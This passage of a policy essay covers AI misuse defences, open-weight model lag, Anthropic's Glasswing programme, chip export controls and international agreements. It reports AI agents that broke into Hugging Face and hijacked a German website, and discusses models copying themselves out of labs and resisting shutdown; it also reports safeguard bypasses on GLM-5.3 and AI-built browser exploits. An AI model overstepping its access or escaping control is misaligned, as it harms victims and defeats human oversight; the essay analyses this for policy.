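This is good evidence that publicity works, but much weaker evidence for the disclosure laws. The facts came out because Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in a separate incident in May, but the public did not learn of it until Reuters reported it months later.

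Lawsuits and new laws also take months or years, while developers update their models every few weeks. Confidential reporting may make companies more candid, but only people allowed to read the reports can respond to them. A confidential notice to the Office of Emergency Services would have given Hugging Face's customers, insurers and most legislators nothing to act on unless officials chose to share it.

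## Strengthening defences against misuse

Even if no government can stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading, hospitals, water companies and software makers can prepare for it by repairing the flaws an attacker would use, keeping backups and practising for emergencies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as the capacity to adapt, and presents this work as a necessary complement to restrictions on what AI models can do.

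The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why restrictions alone are likely to fail against criminals and terrorists. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls every year, even as the cost of training the world's best model rises. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the necessary computation by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two years and 10^24 in four.

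Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Halting frontier development would not remove the problem unless the halt also covered research on efficient training, as Scher and colleagues propose.

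She would instead make the most of the adaptation buffer, the time before a new frontier capability becomes widely available. Governments can lengthen it by delaying the release of open-weight equivalents and by giving defenders good forecasts so they can start early. If tests in January predict a capability that appears in April and spreads in September, defenders have eight months instead of five.

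Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will change society much as electricity and the internet did. They accept that they could be wrong, so they look for policies that help either way. A hospital that can work without its computers is better off whatever AI turns out to be, whereas drastic controls designed for superintelligence could do a lot of damage if AI is an ordinary technology. Their follow-up for the Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accepts that misuse is a real risk but notes that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck.

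Koonin compares his version to civil defence. He would harden critical infrastructure, build the capacity to detect and counter hostile AI systems, and protect model weights and supply chains. He calls this less ambitious than non-proliferation but more achievable. He doesn't say how soon the work must be finished, which depends on how long the buffer lasts.

### Three months or six

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of AI ability to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

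The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its score at 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, in April). They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

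Timing explains part of the difference. Epoch AI made its comparison before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Both figures also grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared, and GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when Z.ai released it in August.

Open-weight models may also be weaker at hacking than at other work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested whether the earlier Kimi K3 could turn software flaws into attacks that take over a target. Kimi K3 succeeded in none of 41 attempts, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, could be the reason. Anthropic's filters block requests to Claude for advanced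 attacks, so training data taken from Claude's answers would contain few examples of them.

GLM-5.2, released in June, is an exception to this pattern. CAISI found that it matched a model from December 2025 in general capability but one from February 2026 in cybersecurity, so it lagged less in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the same model four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven behind on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025 the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. Defenders can probably count on four to seven months for now, but should not count on more.

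### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this strategy on a large scale in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing, which Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined, but did not sell the model to the public. The Chinese technology site 量子位 reports in *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026) that Anthropic offered $100 million of model credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security.

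Anthropic was alone at this level for less than a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI controlled access to GPT-5.5 and could ban people who misused it. GLM-5.3 more or less ended this buffer, which had given defenders about five months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's index also puts GLM-5.3 only five points below Mythos Preview.

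Anthropic's Glasswing found many security flaws, but few were recorded as fixed. By early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, according to the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source software, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

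The figure of 217 understates what Glasswing achieved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits repairs that Microsoft or Cisco made to their own products. The figure of 37,966 overstates the number of real flaws, because it includes 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic withdrew, and most of the rest are unchecked. Anthropic said in October that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). When the new opt-in service began sending reports directly to projects, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports they made public.

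Few of Glasswing's findings have reached the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws. By early November, VulnCheck had traced 442 of the catalogue's 2026 entries to Anthropic, roughly 0.5 per cent of all entries so far that year. VulnCheck had identified real attacks using only two of the 442.

### When early access helps

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists 2,096 flaws waiting with maintainers in early September. By early November, that number had risen to 4,866, while the number marked as fixed had risen from 202 to 217. At 15 repairs every two months, clearing the backlog would take 54 years. The real pace is probably faster, because Anthropic may hear of some repairs late, but it would have to be many times faster to shorten the wait meaningfully.

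Suppose a new model can find 3,000 flaws in a group of projects, and early access gives defenders six months with it before criminals get a similar model. These figures are invented.

| Flaws found per month | Flaws maintainers can repair per month | Repaired after six months | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 500 | 100 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 500 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,800 |

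In the first row, finding flaws is the slow step, so early access to a better model is decisive. In the second, repair is the slow step, so doubling the rate of discovery achieves nothing, while doubling the rate of repair fixes another 600 flaws. Open-source software looks much more like the second row, though a large company with its own security engineers may be closer to the first.

Early access can still be valuable when repair is slow, if maintainers know which flaws to repair first. If 300 of the 3,000 flaws are dangerous and maintainers work in random order, their 600 repairs will fix about 60 of the dangerous ones. If they can identify the dangerous flaws, they can repair all 300 in half the time. False reports make this harder because someone has to read each one before rejecting it.

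AI could also write patches for software flaws. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws. The models' patches often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program behaved. For now, skilled engineers still have to check the patches, though this bottleneck may not last, since both models already have stronger successors.

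Publishing a repair before it reaches users can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the AI model GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The same method failed against Google's Chrome. Both browsers are now updated weekly, which is still too slow against an attack that can take half a day to build. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship.

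### What governments can do

Paying engineers to repair the flaws looks inexpensive. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and can check and repair two flaws a week, or about 100 a year. Fifty engineers could then clear the 4,866 reported flaws in a year for $10 million. Even all 37,966 findings would take about 380 engineers and $76 million, less than the face value of Glasswing's model credits. Winning maintainers' trust would be harder. In 2024, a contributor who had helped with the compression tool XZ Utils for about two years was found to have hidden a back door in it. Governments would do best to fund people the projects already know.

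Security standards matter most for infrastructure, because a power company that skimps on security does not bear all the losses from a blackout. A regulator could require operators to install urgent updates within days, keep control systems off the public internet and show that they can run essential services by hand. As with use-based regulation, a water company can't escape these rules by moving abroad. But rapid updates can break old equipment, so a hospital facing a deadline may also need money for new machines.

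Governments can also hire specialists to attack the computer systems of hospitals and power companies, with their permission, using the best available models, and report what they find. They can test each new open-weight model as soon as it comes out, as AISI and CAISI do, so that defenders know which attacks have become easy. Testing closed models before release gives even earlier warning.

The remaining tool is staged access, in which trusted defenders get a model before everyone else. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how Anthropic reorganised Glasswing and a related programme into three tiers of access in October. A government could make sure that the first tier includes hospitals and small utilities, not only big technology companies. A larger group is also harder to keep secure. If each member had a 1 per cent chance of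 letting an attacker in, the risk of at least one breach would be 11 per cent with 12 members and about 40 per cent with 50. The developer can, however, cut off a stolen account.

None of this delays an open-weight release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the US government's voluntary review reportedly leaves out open-weight models, the models that end the buffer.

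### After the buffer ends

The arrival of GLM-5.3 tested how much the buffer had mattered. A few weeks after its release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. A rush of critical flaws in popular software such as PHP and GitLab followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but says he is nervous about it. He notes that a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the web page.

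So far, companies that run large digital services have borne most of the strain, and public infrastructure has kept working. It is too early to tell whether this is because of Glasswing or because the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared.

Some attacks will remain cheaper than any defence. An attacker could break into Firefox for about $1,000, while Mozilla had to get the fix to some 200 million users. Attacks are also getting cheaper. AISI paid $12.50 per task to run Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents to run the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At that price, criminals can afford to attack small targets, such as a village clinic, that were not worth an expert's time before.

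Clinics like this are also slow to adapt, as are many organisations in poorer countries. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines get an update each month, 3 per cent are still vulnerable after five months, compared with 59 per cent if only a tenth do. A five-month buffer is therefore long enough for a bank with a security team but too short for a clinic with old computers and no technician, and criminals can choose to attack the clinic.

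Biological threats are harder still to defend against, because somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person, while a software fix can be copied at almost no cost. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in a month. This is why Toner's examples for biology are mostly measures a government can prepare in advance, such as stocks of protective equipment, disease monitoring, antivirals that work against many viruses and the screening of DNA orders.

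Toner says explicitly that her argument does not cover AI that escapes human control. An adaptation buffer exists because the best models reach defenders before they reach criminals. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody was misusing them, and one of the models involved was not yet on sale. Hugging Face therefore had no buffer and could not have bought a better model to defend itself. Repairing software does obstruct AI agents as well as human criminals, and Koonin's protection of model weights would make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the laboratory. But an agent inside its developer's network is already past many of the defences that keep criminals out, and if it can find new flaws, repairing the known ones will only slow it down.

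## Chip export controls, national leadership and narrow international agreements

Defenders have time to prepare for a dangerous capability only if the first developer to reach it gives them early access, so it matters who that developer is. Koonin makes American leadership a policy goal in itself. He argues that if capable AI is coming whatever any one country does, American and allied companies should build it first, because they work under democratic norms, do serious safety research and have some duty to disclose. He calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

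Amodei's version focuses more on military power. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his June 2026 essay compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to share supply chains, shut adversaries out of them and tighten controls on chips.

Koonin's argument depends on the leaders being open to scrutiny. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, journalists reported that staff had raised concerns, and California sued the company. A Chinese state project would be unlikely to face such reporting or a lawsuit. But American scrutiny was patchy in 2026. California's disclosure law did not cover the attack, and the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 without explaining the danger. A secret American military project would escape most scrutiny too. Chinese developers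 often publish their weights, so British and American government institutes can test those models without asking permission. The institutes can learn a lot about the models this way, but little about how the developers or the Chinese state behave.

### What a lead can buy

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it by slowing down. Suppose American developers are three months ahead, roughly the gap between Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and the best public American models in early December, and both countries advance at the same pace. If the Americans drop to half speed, China catches up after six months. The Americans will have made three months' worth of progress in that time, which gives them three extra months for safety work. If they drop to a quarter of full speed, China catches up after four months, but they still gain three months. As long as China keeps its pace, the Americans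 can't gain more extra time than the length of their lead.

If chip controls slowed China to 80 per cent of its former pace while American developers went at half speed, the same lead would instead last ten months and give them five extra months. This is the best safety argument for chip controls, but it applies only if American developers slow down.

No American company can use the whole national lead to delay for safety on its own, because its nearest rival is also American. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models were roughly level in November. A company that waited three months for safety reasons would still be level with China but well behind its American competitors. The lead over China provides time for safety only if a law or an agreement slows all the American companies together.

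The Trump administration seems more interested in keeping the US lead in AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. In July China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. An American promise to use a lead in AI carefully offers China little, since China could not enforce it. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to use its lead against them, they have good reason to race harder.

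### From specification to licence

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It can also restrict sales of chips made in Taiwan, because their production relies on American technology.

Officials first have to define which chips the rules cover. They use a score called total processing performance, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

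Chip designers can build products that fall just outside such a definition. The 2022 definition also depended on how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted H100 but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. In November 2023 the United States changed the parameters. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that the new rule closed some indirect routes too, by requiring licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in certain countries.

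Until January 2026, officials presumed they would refuse a licence to export a chip like the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, then replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two limits (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

| Chip | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Exports from the US to China |
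|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the rule | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | presumption of refusal |

A chip also had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design another H800 to fit the new limits. The exporter must meet several other conditions:

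- The sale must not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American customers.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave.
- The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

The volume cap is generous. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so 500,000 of them could in principle reach 10^26 FLOP in less than three days. The cap would keep China behind in total computing power but would not stop Chinese developers from training frontier models.

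China has so far bought few of these chips. In November, Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few because they wanted to build up their own supply.

### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in a foreign data centre, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Sales to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this in May 2026 because exporters might have thought a pause in enforcing another rule also applied to these sales. But a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips and rent them to anyone.

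On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that requires data centres and chip exporters to find out who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. It should work against a large Chinese company that rents openly, but it will work less well against a shell company with a false owner, because the data centre has to identify the real owner itself and loses a customer if it succeeds.

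Smuggling makes chip export controls weaker than they appear from the licensing rules alone. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that the group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. Scher and colleagues' figures imply a price of about $31,000 per H100, so $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. That is about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling into China by the end of 2025.

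In another case, Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and Johnson writes that some of the chips may have gone to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips.

### The effect on Chinese models

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any chip. The developers say the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and Moonshot's president has made a similar complaint.

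The gap between the countries has stayed small, however. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The three-month lag of K3.1 Pro comes from a different method, so it doesn't prove that the gap has shrunk. But neither figure is evidence that four years of controls have widened it. China has stayed this close with about a seventh of the computing power that the United States has added since 2022.

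More efficient training explains part of this, and smuggled and rented chips probably explain some of the rest. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on American models' answers, which chip controls can't prevent. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which the White House accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

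The controls may limit how much AI China can run more than they limit the quality of its best model. One training run needs a large cluster for a few months, whereas serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents needs chips continuously. Now that these agents help build new models, a chip shortage could slow Chinese research more than it did in 2024.

Chinese commentators argue that further controls will only make their companies self-sufficient sooner. The small number of H200 orders fits this view, and it also weakens the case for selling China American chips to keep it dependent on them. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and however much it wants to replace Nvidia, Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. Controls on chip-making machines matter most for China's ability to catch up.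 Smugglers can carry finished chips in a suitcase, but an ASML machine fills a room and needs the company's engineers to keep it running.

### When a narrow agreement might hold

Unlike export controls, international agreements need China's consent. Koonin thinks a general treaty on AI development would be futile. He would instead seek agreements on narrow dangers where the harm would be severe, legitimate uses are few, and compliance can be at least partly checked. His model is the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, though Syria had used chemical weapons after joining.

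Parties have little to gain from breaking an agreement that covers technology with few legitimate uses. In the formula for deterring violations of a halt, cutting the cheater's gain from 1,000 to 10 while the penalty stays at 100 lowers the required chance of detection from 91 per cent to 9 per cent, so even weak inspections can protect such an agreement.

### Screening DNA orders

Koonin uses DNA synthesis screening as a template. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that manufacture it. Before filling an order, a careful company compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a biologist examines the order and the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Very few customers have a legitimate need for such sequences, so screening causes most researchers no more than an occasional delay.

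Compliance is unusually easy to check because an inspector can pose as a customer. If a company misses 20 per cent of dangerous orders, ten independent test orders have an 89 per cent chance of exposing it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in a test. The fragments were harmless as sent, but the test showed that screening was poor.

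No treaty requires gene synthesis companies to screen their orders. Many large companies do so voluntarily, but a terrorist needs only one that doesn't. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy in May 2025, and officials missed the 90-day deadline. Anthropic was still asking for screening in its June 2026 proposals. Koonin notes that AI executives have signed a letter calling for stricter rules on DNA sequences, but that the letter doesn't address whether biosecurity rules should apply to AI companies.

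AI also makes screening harder, as Koonin points out, because it can help design dangerous sequences that no database contains. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that screening software often missed toxins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work as toxins. Screening companies will have to keep updating their software as the design tools improve.

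An agreement on screening DNA orders is much more promising than a similar agreement on AI models. Screening works because anyone who wants to build a virus needs physical DNA, whichever AI model advised them. Koonin suggests similar agreements on AI systems designed to develop biological or chemical agents. But a general-purpose model can help with such work without being designed for it, and inspectors looking for specialised models would face the verification problem he describes.

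### Nuclear command and autonomous weapons

Koonin's second candidate is a ban on AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command and control, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. Both sides would be safer without such attacks, because leaders whose systems failed in a crisis might launch their missiles for fear of losing them. However, hackers who break into a command network to spy leave much the same traces as hackers who plan to disable it, so neither side could easily tell whether the other was complying.

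In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a related principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said that Trump and Xi extended it to AI in military decisions generally when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Nobody can inspect the software in another country's launch systems, so this agreement fails Koonin's third test. Neither president has much reason to hand such decisions to a machine, so the agreement may hold anyway, but it probably changes little.

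Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without meaningful human control, are a harder case because they offer real military benefits. For example, an autonomous drone can keep operating when the enemy jams the radio signal that a human-steered drone depends on. The two kinds of drone can also look identical, since the difference may be a software update. The agreement in Shenzhen covers only "major" actions, so it would not apply to most drone strikes.

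States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention for more than a decade, but its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for further talks, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In September 2026, ministers at a forum in New York urged states to open treaty negotiations at the convention's review conference in November. A treaty without Russia or the United States could still stigmatize the weapons, as the 1997 ban did with landmines, but it would not bind some of the countries most likely to use them.

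### Détente, coalition or sabotage

Two other Hoover papers, which Koonin sets beside his own, go further. Ferguson cites the history of nuclear brinkmanship to argue for arms control and a rapid détente with China. Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues think past arms control is "not a very good template for this problem". They propose a coalition of states and companies that would jointly assess AI threats and develop countermeasures.

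The coalition can start without China, which is its main advantage over Ferguson's plan. It would help against criminals and hostile states, but it gives China no reason to slow down. Détente could slow both the United States and China, but only if each can check what the other is doing. Koonin's narrow agreements would be the least burdensome but would do the least to reduce the danger of losing control of a superintelligence. The plans are partly compatible, since a government negotiating limits needs good assessments of what the other side can do. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise negotiated arms limits while maintaining their alliances.

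Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI would sabotage the project. The state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none should try for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position.

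The nuclear comparison is weak. A missile launch is unmistakable, but no single event marks the start of a bid for dominance, especially when AI companies improve their models every few weeks, so a state might strike too late or attack an ordinary commercial project. Threats of cyberattack are also hard to make credible, because a state that reveals how it would get into a data centre helps the owner keep it out.

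Sabotage may not achieve much either. Bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. If each attack delayed a project by two months and the attacker succeeded twice a year, the project would lose a third of its time but would still continue. Like enforcing a halt by force, sabotage could start a war and would give both sides a reason to hide their chips.

A defender of the theory can reply that frightened states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. That is plausible, and it gives governments a reason to say in advance what they would regard as a bid for dominance. The risk of sabotage might also persuade governments to accept inspections, which would reassure nervous rivals that there is nothing to attack.

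### From New York to Shenzhen

In 2026, diplomats made more progress on starting talks about AI than on limiting it. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

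World leaders then met at the United Nations in New York. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI, describes several warnings and proposals, none of them binding. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

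During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two countries made two modest agreements. They would continue the dialogue, with another round due by November, and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still called it artificial intelligence.

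The channel could still be useful. If runaway agents like those that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might have taken the break-in for an American attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and would do the sender little harm beyond embarrassment, so Koonin's theory predicts that states will keep this kind of agreement.

The meeting in Shenzhen showed the limits of this approach. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump again opposed global rules. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. The Commerce Department had announced its new chip rule three days before the meeting.

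Chips are probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in return for slower AI development. But in January the United States relaxed its export rules on H200 chips without obtaining any limit on Chinese AI. Trump had instead asked for 25 per cent of the sales revenue. Since China now orders few H200s, a serious offer would have to include better chips or chip-making machines, which would also help China most if it later broke the agreement.

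## Keeping a later halt possible

A government that doubts a halt is possible or necessary now might still want one later, for example after a serious accident. It can let developers continue while trying to keep a later halt possible. Today's trade decisions affect what it could do about AI years from now, because governments cannot easily take back chips that companies have already sold.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the option to halt AI development later. It starts from the draft agreement that Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Barnett argues that a government that only wants to slow or steer AI would need largely the same monitoring as one that wants to halt it, because both would have to know what people are doing with their chips.

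### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett sorts 15 developments into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Development | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | States lose track of existing chips or of new chip production | Difficult |
| Hardware | Owners learn to fool the devices that monitor chips | Possible |
| Training thresholds | Training becomes more efficient, or new kinds of AI make thresholds obsolete | Almost impossible |
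| Training thresholds | Developers train across many small sites, or limits on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without human help | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or geopolitics changes for the worse | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody will enforce the rules | Possible |

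The developments with the worst rating all involve information, which a government can't seize the way it could seize hidden chips. It can't even be sure that every copy of a finished model has been deleted, because training leaves copies on many machines and the weights of the top open models, at about a terabyte, fit on one portable drive. A developer that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a foreign government.

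Other states would then have to control inference, which is much harder than controlling training. A model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but run on only a few. If it could also copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down, only desperate options would remain. Barnett cites a RAND report that explored knocking out electronics with electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet.

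He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, if it could substantially help someone develop a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that was very good at AI research would count even if it could not hurt anyone itself.

Barnett thinks governments could overcome some of the political obstacles. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites while deeply distrusting each other. A war between the United States and China would be a much greater obstacle to a halt, since it could end talks and push both sides to build AI faster.

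### How a compute threshold wears away

A compute threshold works only if dangerous models need more computation than it allows. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If better methods divide that requirement by r every year, the capability takes 10^26 / r^t FLOP after t years. The table gives the results after three years. Its last column shows how long the training run would take on 16 H100 chips if the model fitted in their memory. That is the largest cluster that owners could keep undeclared under Scher and colleagues' draft.

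| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10^26 | 200 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^24 | 7 years |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 10 weeks |
| 20 times | 10^22 | 9 days |
| 60 times | 5 × 10^20 | 8 hours |

If methods improve threefold a year, the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would still rule out this training run after three years. If they improve tenfold a year, the run would by then need only a tenth of the computation the limit allows, so governments would have to lower the threshold and inspect much smaller clusters. Cheaper chips add to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Together with threefold annual progress in methods, that would make the run almost 60 times cheaper after three years.

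Barnett cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

### Why the estimates differ so much

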